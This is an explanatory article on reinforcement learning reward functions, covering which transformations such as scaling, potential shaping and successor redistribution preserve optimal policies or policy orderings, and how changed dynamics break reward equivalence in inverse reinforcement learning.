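# When reward functions with identical optimal policies lead to different behaviour

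## Rewards, policies and what it means to share an optimum

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen to an agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent's task is to make the total of these numbers over time as large as possible. Behaviour that achieves this is optimal for that reward function.

Many reward functions have the same optimal behaviour. Sometimes the reason is trivial, as when a robot's reward is measured in cents instead of dollars. But two rewards can also have the same best course of action and differ in everything else, such as how bad the second-best course is. These differences can affect what the agent does once it makes mistakes or its surroundings change. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked out which changes to a reward leave the optimum unchanged, and under what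 conditions. Their results matter to engineers who adjust a reward to speed up learning, and to anyone who tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook illustrates it with a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

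A state is a situation the agent can be in. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. Suppose that a search on a high battery leaves the battery high half the time and low the other half. Suppose also that a search on a low battery leaves it low half the time, and that otherwise the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

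The reward R(s, a, s') is what the agent gets when it takes action a in state s and ends up in state s'. A robot that searches for cans on a low battery might earn 2, one for each can it picks up, if the battery lasts, and −3 if it has to be rescued. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is −0.5, and many texts write down only this average, as R(s, a). That is fine until the dynamics change. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, R(s, a) matches R(s, a, s') only relative to one particular set of transition probabilities. With a more reliable battery, the average would be higher, although the rewards for a successful search and for a rescue would not change.

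Rewards arrive over time, so the problem also has to fix how much a later reward counts. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of events, shrunk in this way:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal policy even when the rewards stay the same. An agent at a fork goes left or right and returns to the fork every two steps. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. Always going left has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right has a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²). Left is therefore better when γ is below one half, right is better when γ is above it, and they tie at exactly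 one half.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between searching and waiting". The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and V(s') is the expected return from s' onwards. Recharging shows how much an action's value can differ from its reward. It earns no reward itself, and all of its value comes from what the robot can do afterwards with a full battery.

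An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return under a given reward, dynamics and discount factor. If searching on a high battery gives the robot an average reward of 2, waiting gives 1 and γ is 0.9, the optimal policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Its expected returns satisfy V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5V(high) + 0.5V(low)] and V(low) = 0.9V(high), which give about 13.8 and 12.4. On a low battery, if the robot acts optimally afterwards, the expected return is about 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. The optimal policy alone doesn't show that waiting is nearly as good as recharging.

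### Reading a reward off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes typical users such as a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert pilots in order to reproduce their flying. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a model's answers, and uses the width of that distribution to measure how many different rewards fit.

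For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who credit the observation to Stuart Russell in 1998, note that the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. If two rewards have the same optimal policies, two optimal agents, one with each reward, can behave identically for ever.

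Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that it does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. An engineer who only wants a machine to fly as the pilot flew, in the same aircraft and conditions, can use any candidate reward under which the pilot's way of flying is the only optimal one. The all-zero reward would not work, because it makes every way of flying optimal. The ambiguity is a problem for an observer who wants to know what the pilot was trying to achieve, because the candidates may imply quite different goals.

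### Three options and three rewards

A single decision is enough to show how rewards with the same optimum can differ. An agent picks A, B or C, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Each action leads to its outcome with certainty, and since nothing comes later the discount factor plays no part. Here are three reward functions, with the rewards for A, B and C in that order:

- R1 = (10, 9, 0)
- R2 = (10, 0, 9)
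- R3 = (10, 1, 0)

Under all three, the only optimal policy is to choose A every time. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal learns from its first choice of A that A's reward is at least as high as B's and C's. Watching the agent choose A a million times adds nothing further. R1, R2 and R3 are all consistent with these observations, and so is (0, 0, 0). Larger problems have the same structure. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts from Ng and Russell's theorem that an observed optimal policy restricts the reward only through a set of linear inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state.

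A is the best option under both R1 and R2. Under R1, B is almost as good as A and C is worthless, while under R2, C is almost as good as A and B is worthless.

R1 and R3 both rank the options A, then B, then C, but their rankings differ once they include policies that choose at random. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C has an expected return of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 under both rewards. Always choosing B returns 9 under R1, which is better than the coin toss, but 1 under R3, which is worse.

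| Policy | Expected return under R1 | Under R2 | Under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between A and C | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |

The coin does not have to be fair. If the agent picks A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected return is 10p under both R1 and R3. B is better than this mixture under R1 when p is below 0.9, but under R3 only when p is below 0.1. For any p between 0.1 and 0.9, B is therefore better than the mixture under R1 and worse under R3.

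R1 and R3 differ by more than a change of unit or zero point. Both assign 10 to A and 0 to C, which fixes the unit and the zero, but R1 assigns 9 to B and R3 assigns 1. Doubling R1 to (20, 18, 0) is only a change of unit, since it doubles every expected return and leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. Economists draw the same distinction in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, where a person's preferences between sure things fix only the order of the utilities, while preferences between lotteries fix everything except the unit and the zero.

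Skalse and Abate define two senses in which reward functions can be equivalent. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies if exactly the same policies are best under each, even if the rankings of all other policies differ. They have the same policy ordering if they rank every pair of policies the same way, including random policies. The second condition is stronger because reward functions with the same policy ordering must have the same optimal policies, whereas R1, R2 and R3 have the same optimal policy but no two of them order the rest the same way. For each equivalence, there is an exact class of changes to a reward function that preserves it.

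The weaker condition compares whole sets of optimal policies, so ties matter. The reward (10, 10, 0) is not equivalent to R1 even in this weaker sense, because it makes A, B and any mixture of the two optimal. But an observer who sees only A chosen cannot rule it out, since an agent that is indifferent between A and B might happen to pick A every time. A record of optimal choices can therefore leave open more rewards than the ones that share all their optimal policies.

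### What the equivalence takes for granted

R1, R2 and R3 are interchangeable for an agent that always picks A only if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If A becomes unavailable, an optimal agent with R1 takes B and an optimal agent with R2 takes C. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, argues more generally that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the dynamics, the available options, the chooser's information, and the analyst's assumptions about random influences. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion for inverse reinforcement learning. Under the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity in the inferred reward causes no problems in the environment where the reward was inferred, but they can guarantee nothing when it is used in a new one.

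The agent also has to optimise exactly, always taking an action of the highest value and giving no weight to anything besides the reward. Picking B by mistake loses 1 unit of reward under R1, 10 under R2 and 9 under R3. If an agent makes mistakes more often when they lose less reward, its mistakes carry information about the reward that its best choices do not.

The optimisation also has to finish, but a learning algorithm passes through many policies on its way to the best one and may stop at any of them. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call optimality an ideal that agents can only approximate. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that the fastest computers of the day would need thousands of years to solve it exactly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy ordering, not only the optimal policies, because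 the algorithms used in practice aren't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

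## Which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged

Four kinds of change to a reward function leave the optimal policies unchanged. Three of them, positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution, also preserve the ranking of all the other policies. The fourth, the general optimality-preserving change, includes these three as special cases but guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same.

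### Positive scaling

The simplest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R'(s, a, s') = c · R(s, a, s')

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c multiplies every expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as it did when R1 was doubled. With c = 2, the can-collecting robot's optimal expected return from a high battery rises from about 13.8 to 27.6, and the loss from waiting once instead of searching rises from about 0.38 to 0.76. The constant must be positive because multiplying by zero makes all policies equally good and multiplying by a negative number reverses their ranking.

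Adding a constant k to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the agent acts for ever, because it adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. If the agent can end the episode, the constant can change which policies are optimal, because longer episodes collect it more times. Suppose the agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or continue, which gives 0 and leaves it in the same state. With γ = 0.9, it should finish at once, since waiting one step cuts the return to 4.5. If 1 is added to both rewards, finishing at once returns 6 but continuing for ever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the optimal policy is never to finish.

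### Potential shaping

An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The agent learns under the modified reward, and the engineer then uses the resulting policy on the original problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes the results as varying.

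An added bonus can easily change the optimal policy. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to look after its battery and adds a bonus of 2 to every step that ends with the battery high. Waiting on a high battery now earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step, for a return of 30. The previously optimal policy, searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one, returns only about 26.9. The robot now does best by waiting on a high battery and never searching for a can.

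Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards of the wrong form, and identified a form that avoids them. The engineer chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is zero at terminal states, and changes the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) adds γΦ(s') when the agent arrives in s' and subtracts Φ(s) when it takes a step from s. The battery bonus included only the first half. With Φ(high) = 2/0.9, or about 2.2, and Φ(low) = 0, the agent gains 2 each time it arrives in the high state but loses 2.2 on each step that starts there. Standing still on a high battery then loses a net 0.2 or so per step, and searching is optimal again.

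To see why this works for every potential, add up the extra rewards along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shrinking later ones by the discount factor:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) that comes out of the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps only the two ends remain:

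γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode has ended, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and a function on finitely many states is bounded. Either way, the new return is

G' = G − Φ(s₀)

The action value Q(s, a) is an average of returns that all start in s, so it falls by Φ(s):

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) depends only on the state, so every action available in a state loses the same amount of value and the best action stays the best. The value of the state also falls by that amount, V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), so the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), doesn't change. None of these steps uses the transition probabilities or assumes that the policy is optimal. Potential shaping therefore preserves the comparison between any two policies under any dynamics.

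The table shows the robot example with Φ(high) = 10, Φ(low) = 0 and γ = 0.9. The values and advantages are for a robot that acts optimally after the first action.

| Battery and action | Average reward before | After | Value before | After | Advantage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, search | 2 | −3.5 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| High, wait | 1 | 0 | 13.4 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Low, recharge | 0 | 9 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0 |
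| Low, wait | 1 | 1 | 12.2 | 12.2 | −0.2 |
| Low, search | −0.5 | 4 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −1.1 |

When the battery is high, shaping gives waiting a higher immediate reward (0) than searching (−3.5). Searching is still optimal because it often leads to a low battery, where the robot can collect 9 for recharging.

Adding a constant k to every reward is also a case of potential shaping when the agent acts forever. Skalse and Abate set Φ to k/(γ − 1) in every state, so that γΦ − Φ = k. This isn't allowed in the example of finishing or continuing, because the potential must be zero once the episode ends. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse to the telescoping argument. If a change to the reward shifts the return of every conceivable course of events from a given state by the same amount, the change must be potential shaping.

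The cancellation requires the potential to stay fixed. If Φ(s₁) changes between the agent's arrival in s₁ and its departure, there is a remainder, which may depend on the route. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the classical guarantee for potentials that do not vary with time, and notes that in current systems the guidance often changes during training.

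### In what sense potential shaping is necessary

Ng and colleagues also claimed that potential shaping is necessary, in the sense that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the decision problem. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, states the corresponding assumption that the transition probabilities could be anything. People often shorten the result to "necessary and sufficient for preserving the optimal policy", which omits the qualification and sounds as if no other addition could ever be safe.

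The choice between A, B and C shows why the qualification matters. All three actions start from the same state and end the episode, so potential shaping can only subtract the same number from all three rewards. It can turn R1 = (10, 9, 0) into (7, 6, −3), but not into R2 = (10, 0, 9). Adding (0, −9, 9) does turn R1 into R2, and A remains the only optimal action. But the same addition can change the optimal action when the original reward is different. For example, it turns (10, 0, 5) into (10, −9, 14), which makes C optimal instead of A.

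Engineers who shape rewards usually don't know the dynamics or the optimal policy in advance, so they have good reason to stick to potential-based changes. The set of changes that preserve the optimal policies is much larger for someone who wants to know which rewards fit an agent's behaviour in one known environment.

### Successor redistribution

If the outcome of an action is uncertain, one can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another so that the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution. The condition, for every state s and action a, is

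E[R'(s, a, s')] = E[R(s, a, s')]

When the battery is low, a search gives the robot a reward of 2 if it brings back cans and −3 if it runs flat and needs rescuing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average reward is −0.5. Swapping the two rewards leaves this average unchanged, so every policy has the same expected return as before, even though the robot is now rewarded for running flat and penalised for bringing back cans. An observer who believed the swapped reward would be badly wrong about what the designer wanted but would still predict the optimal behaviour correctly.

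When the two outcomes are not equally likely, the changes to their rewards must be inversely proportional to their probabilities. If the battery died in only one search out of five, raising the reward for a rescue by 4 would require lowering the reward for a success by 1, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Transitions that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. For example, recharging always leaves the battery high, so no policy would gain from a reward of a million for recharging and ending up with a low battery.

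Successor redistribution does not change expected returns because a reward enters the action value Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')] only through its average over successor states. Rearranging the equation gives E[R(s, a, s')] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')], so a policy's action values determine the average reward for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues conclude that two rewards give a policy the same action values if and only if they differ by successor redistribution.

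This freedom does not appear in some earlier work because of its notation for rewards. As Skalse and Abate point out, Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch let it depend on the state and action. In both cases, an action taken in a given state has the same reward whatever its outcome, so reward cannot be moved between outcomes.

### The general optimality-preserving change

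Scaling, shaping and redistribution keep far more than the optimal policies, since none of them disturbs the comparison between two bad policies. If only the optimum has to survive, there is a lot more room. Skalse and colleagues define an optimality-preserving transformation as a change from R to R' for which some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under the old reward R.

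By this definition, we can construct a reward function with the same optimal policies by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state. We then set the average reward for each action to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')] if the action was optimal, and to any value below that expression if it was not. Ψ is the new optimal value function, which gives the expected return of an agent that behaves optimally.

If we apply the recipe to the robot with Ψ equal to zero in both states, the average reward must be 0 for searching on a high battery and for recharging on a low one, and negative for everything else. For example, it could be −1 for waiting on a high battery, −100 for waiting on a low battery and −0.01 for searching on a low battery. Under the original reward, a robot with a low battery lost about 0.24 by waiting instead of recharging, and about 1.12 by searching. Under the new reward, it loses 100 by waiting and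 0.01 by searching. The new reward keeps no information about the cans and the rescues beyond which action they made best in each state.

The proof that this always works rests on the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It describes the optimal value V*(s), the highest expected return that the agent can get from state s:

V*(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[R'(s, a, s') + γV*(s')]

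Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R. For that action, the condition on Ψ holds with equality, and the left side never exceeds Ψ(s) for any action. So Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left side over all actions, which means Ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for R'. Only one function satisfies this equation for a given reward, dynamics and discount factor, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R', and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones under R'. By definition, these are the actions that are optimal under R, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

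The converse also holds. If two rewards have the same optimal policies, the condition follows from the Bellman equation when Ψ is the optimal value function of the second reward. This gives Skalse and Abate's theorem that two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.

In the choice between A, B and C, the characterisation only requires the rewards for B and C to be lower than the reward for A, which is the value of Ψ at the start. R1, R2, R3 and (−5, −6, −1000) all meet this condition.

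### When two rewards rank every policy alike

Skalse and colleagues left open the question of which changes to a reward preserve the whole policy ordering. Skalse and Abate answer it by showing that two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution, applied in any order, turns one into the other.

One direction is easy. Redistribution leaves every policy's expected return alone, shaping subtracts the same amount from all of them, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive number. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start, then after any combination of the three

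J'(π) = aJ(π) + b

with a positive, and no two policies change places.

For the other direction, Skalse and Abate write the expected return as a sum over transitions, where each term is the reward for a transition times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to make that transition. The return is therefore a linear function of these counts. Because policies can choose at random, the possible counts fill a solid region instead of a few isolated points. Two linear functions can rank all the points of such a region alike only if one equals the other times a positive number plus a constant. The coin tosses between A and C separated R1 from R3 for the same reason. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to show that no fourth kind of change produces J' = aJ + b.

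In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. For each of the 40 pairs of a state and an action, redistribution can vary the 10 outcome rewards freely as long as their average stays fixed, which gives 9 degrees of freedom per pair and 360 in total. Shaping adds 10 more, one for each state's potential, which leaves 30 of the 400. The counts of transitions also vary in exactly 30 independent directions, so no other change to the reward keeps the differences in return between policies the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes those differences but not the ranking of policies. Even the complete ranking of all policies, including the random ones, therefore leaves most of the reward function undetermined.

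There is also a practical way to check whether two rewards have the same ordering. Pick any one policy and compute the advantage of every action under it, once for each reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this calculation, which they call value-adjusted levelling, removes the effects of shaping and redistribution and nothing else. The two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when one set of advantages is a positive multiple of the other. With "always A" as the policy, the advantages of A, B and C are:

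| Reward | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| R1 = (10, 9, 0) | (0, −1, −10) |
| Doubled R1 = (20, 18, 0) | (0, −2, −20) |
| R2 = (10, 0, 9) | (0, −10, −1) |
| R3 = (10, 1, 0) | (0, −9, −10) |

Only the first two rows are proportional to each other. All four rows have their only zero at A. When the policy is optimal under both rewards, the zeros mark the optimal actions. Rewards with the same optimal policies therefore have zeros in the same places, and rewards with the same ordering also have proportional values everywhere else.

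In the smallest decision problem, with one state and two actions, rewards with the same optimal policies always order all policies the same way. Policies there differ only in how often they pick one of the actions, A. Either more A is better, or less A is better, or it makes no difference, and you can tell which from the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that in every larger problem, for any dynamics and any discount factor, there are rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings. Their proof is another counting argument. With 2 states and 3 actions, there are 7 possible sets of optimal actions in each state (any non-empty subset of the 3 actions), and so 49 combinations. But there are infinitely many policy orderings, so many of them must share a combination.

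The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, but in some cases the optimal policies do determine the ordering. If A and B tie for best and C is worse, as under (10, 10, 0), policies rank higher the less often they pick C. The reward (10, 10, 9) produces the same ranking because it is one tenth of (10, 10, 0) plus 9. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies tie. Skalse and Abate call these cases marginal and expect that rewards with the same optimal policies can typically have very different orderings.

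### Why one optimal policy is not enough

Two rewards can share an optimal policy without having the same set of optimal policies, and the theorem about optimal policies distinguishes such rewards. For example, every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, but replacing R1 with zero is not an optimality-preserving change. The only possible Ψ is then zero, so B and C reach equality along with A, although neither was optimal under R1. The definition excludes this change because it requires equality exactly when an action is optimal under R1. If it also allowed equality for other actions, replacing any reward with zero would count as optimality-preserving.

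An agent that breaks ties alphabetically picks A under R1 and also under (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 0). Someone who sees only its choices cannot tell these four rewards apart, although each has a different set of optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that any tie-breaking rule that ever leaves out an optimal action gives the same report for some rewards whose optimal policies differ. For a single choice among three options, this follows from counting, because there are 7 possible sets of optimal actions and an observer who sees one action can distinguish at most 3 cases.

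Skalse and colleagues show that the observer can learn as much from one optimal policy as from the whole set, provided that policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. The exact probabilities don't matter, because every split among tied actions is equally optimal.

These results also require knowing what the policy would do in every state. Skalse and Abate count a policy as optimal only if it takes optimal actions in all states, including those it never reaches. A policy that would act badly in a state it never visits can still have the highest expected return from the start, but it isn't optimal under this stricter definition. A record of actual behaviour covers only the visited states, so it constrains the reward even less. Skalse and colleagues explain that the rewards in unvisited states can then take almost any value. The reward for entering one of those states may have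 to fall to compensate, so that the policy has no incentive to go there.

### The environment inside the definitions

Two of the four changes refer to the transition probabilities, and two refer to the discount factor.

| Change | Condition | Depends on | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | R' = cR, with c > 0 | Neither | Policy ordering |
| Potential shaping | R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Discount factor | Policy ordering |
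| Successor redistribution | E[R'] = E[R] | Dynamics | Policy ordering |
| Optimality-preserving change | E[R' + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly for optimal actions | Both | Optimal policies |

Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards rank policies the same way for one distribution of starting states, they do so for every such distribution, provided that the agent can reach every state.

The shaping term must use the agent's own discount factor. If Φ(high) = 10 and an engineer computes the shaping term with γ = 0.9 for an agent whose discount factor is 0.5, the agent receives 9 each time it arrives in the high state, but the 10 subtracted on the next step counts for only 5. The sum no longer telescopes, and the agent gains 4 on each arrival. The redistribution that swapped the robot's rewards for a successful search and a rescue likewise depends on the battery, because it keeps the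 average at −0.5 only while the two outcomes are equally likely.

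## When actions lead to different outcomes

When an action can have several outcomes, its value depends on the probability and reward of each outcome. An agent's choices reveal only the combination of the two. If the transition dynamics change while the states and actions stay the same, two reward functions that had the same optimal policies can then have different ones.

### A gamble with its payoffs swapped

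An agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble that wins half the time. Reward function W gives 4 for a win and 0 for a loss, while L gives 0 for a win and 4 for a loss. The gamble is worth 2 on average under both, so an agent with either reward function gambles.

W and L also give every suboptimal policy the same expected return. A policy that gambles with probability q has an expected return of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q under both. The two rewards differ only by successor redistribution, so we cannot distinguish them from records of choices made at these odds.

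Now suppose the gamble wins nine times out of ten. It is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 under W and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 under L. An agent with W still gambles, and an agent with L switches to the safe action.

| Chance of winning | Gamble's value under W | Under L | Best choice under W | Under L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Safe | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Gamble | Gamble |
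| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Gamble | Safe |

W and L lead to the same choice as long as the chance of winning stays between 0.25 and 0.75. Other rewards are far more sensitive to small changes in the odds. Reward X gives −1000 for a win and 1004 for a loss, so at even odds the gamble is again worth 2. If the chance of winning rises to 0.51, its value under X drops to 0.51 × (−1000) + 0.49 × 1004 = −18.04, while under W it rises slightly, to 2.04.

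Raising the chance of winning by δ changes the gamble's value by δ times the difference between the two payoffs. The value drops from 2 to below the safe action's value of 1 only if the payoff for losing exceeds the payoff for winning by more than 1/δ. However small δ is, some reward function has a gap that large.

### Any change in the odds is enough

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward R1 and any change in dynamics, we can choose any number as a target for each action whose outcome probabilities change. There is then a reward R2 that differs from R1 only by successor redistribution under the old dynamics, and whose average reward for each of those actions under the new dynamics equals its target.

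The proof solves two equations for each action. In the gamble, the unknowns are the payoff w for a win and the payoff l for a loss. Suppose we want the gamble to be worth 100 once the chance of winning is 0.9:

0.5w + 0.5l = 2

0.9w + 0.1l = 100

The solution is w = 124.5 and l = −120.5. If the new chance is only 0.51, a solution still exists, but with more extreme payoffs, w = 4902 and l = −4898. Two such equations can contradict each other only if the coefficients in one are a multiple of those in the other. Since both sets of coefficients are probabilities that add up to 1, the multiple would have to be 1, and the odds would not have changed.

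The result applies to all evidence that successor redistribution leaves unchanged, including the action values and everything one can calculate from them. Even an observer who knew exactly how much the agent values each action at even odds would not know whether it wants to win. Skalse and colleagues mention the common practice of training in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

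Skalse and Abate also conclude that if the dynamics differ for even one action in one state, some rewards that the old evidence cannot separate have different optimal policies under the new dynamics. They measure how different such rewards can be using a distance called STARC, which removes the effects of potential shaping and successor redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same length, and takes half the straight-line distance between them. STARC ranges from 0, for two rewards with the same policy ordering, to 1, for two with exactly opposite orderings. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose in the worst case by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

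Their second theorem is that, however little the dynamics have changed, the rewards consistent with the old evidence always include pairs whose distance under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

In the gamble, let D be the reward that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for the safe action. At even odds D averages zero, so adding any multiple of it to W, however large, changes no policy's value. L is W − 4D, and X is W − 1004D. At any other odds D's average isn't zero, so a large enough multiple of it outweighs W. If the chance of winning has risen, a large positive multiple makes the gamble look excellent and a large negative one makes it look terrible. If the chance has fallen, these effects are reversed.

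Skalse and Abate give a second illustration, on a grid whose edges wrap around. During training the floor is slippery. An agent that tries to move right ends up one square to the right, or diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work similarly. In the new environment it moves exactly as intended. Their two rewards depend only on the direction in which the agent actually moves. The following numbers have the property they describe:

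| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On the dry floor the agent never moves diagonally, so it earns the most by going right for ever under the first reward and left for ever under the second.

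### Why potential shaping survives

Potential shaping, by contrast, preserves the policy ordering as long as the discount factor stays the same, because the telescoping proof holds under any dynamics.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from a given starting state if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. The result holds even in environments where the transition probabilities depend on the distant past.

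Successor redistribution is missing from that list, although it isn't always harmful. In an example from Skalse and Abate, only one action in one state earns any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to one state and 0.5 if it leads to another, and a second function swaps the two numbers. The action's expected reward is positive whatever the odds, so both functions rank policies by how often and how early they take it. W and L, by contrast, can have different optimal actions because the safe action earns 1, and at some odds the gamble is worth less than 1 under one function and more than 1 under the other.

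### Rewards for pressing a button

The robustness of potential shaping seems to contradict an influential paper. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a shaped reward may stop producing optimal behaviour when the dynamics change. Their example is a deterministic environment in which action a in state s leads to the state T(s, a), with a reward that depends only on the state and the action:

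R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

In the original environment this is ordinary potential shaping. But the potential in the formula belongs to the state that the action used to lead to. If the action now leads to T'(s, a), the reward is

R'(s, a) = [R(s, a) + γΦ(T'(s, a)) − Φ(s)] + γ[Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T'(s, a))]

The first bracket is the original reward with correct shaping for the new dynamics, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second is an error that varies by action, so it can change which action is best. If outcomes are uncertain, the same formula holds with the next state's potential replaced by its averages under the old and new probabilities.

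Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. From S, button a leads to A and button b leads to B, and both A and B lead only back to S. The agent earns 1 for a visit to A and −1 for a visit to B, with no discounting. Shaping with the potential Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 moves these rewards to the step out of S. One can write the result as a reward for the state reached (1 for A, −1 for B) or for the button pressed (1 for a, −1 for b). The transitions then change so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The table shows the total reward for one round trip.

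| Button and destination | Original reward | Shaping by place reached | Shaping by button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap: a, to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the swap: b, to B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the swap: a, to B | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| After the swap: b, to A | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, an agent rewarded for pressing the button keeps pressing a and visits B forever, while an agent rewarded for reaching the place presses b, as it should.

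Turning a reward for places into a reward for buttons is a case of successor redistribution, because it replaces the reward for every outcome, even one that never happens, with the average reward under the old dynamics. When the dynamics change, the shaping is still harmless, but the averaging fails because it relies on the old dynamics.

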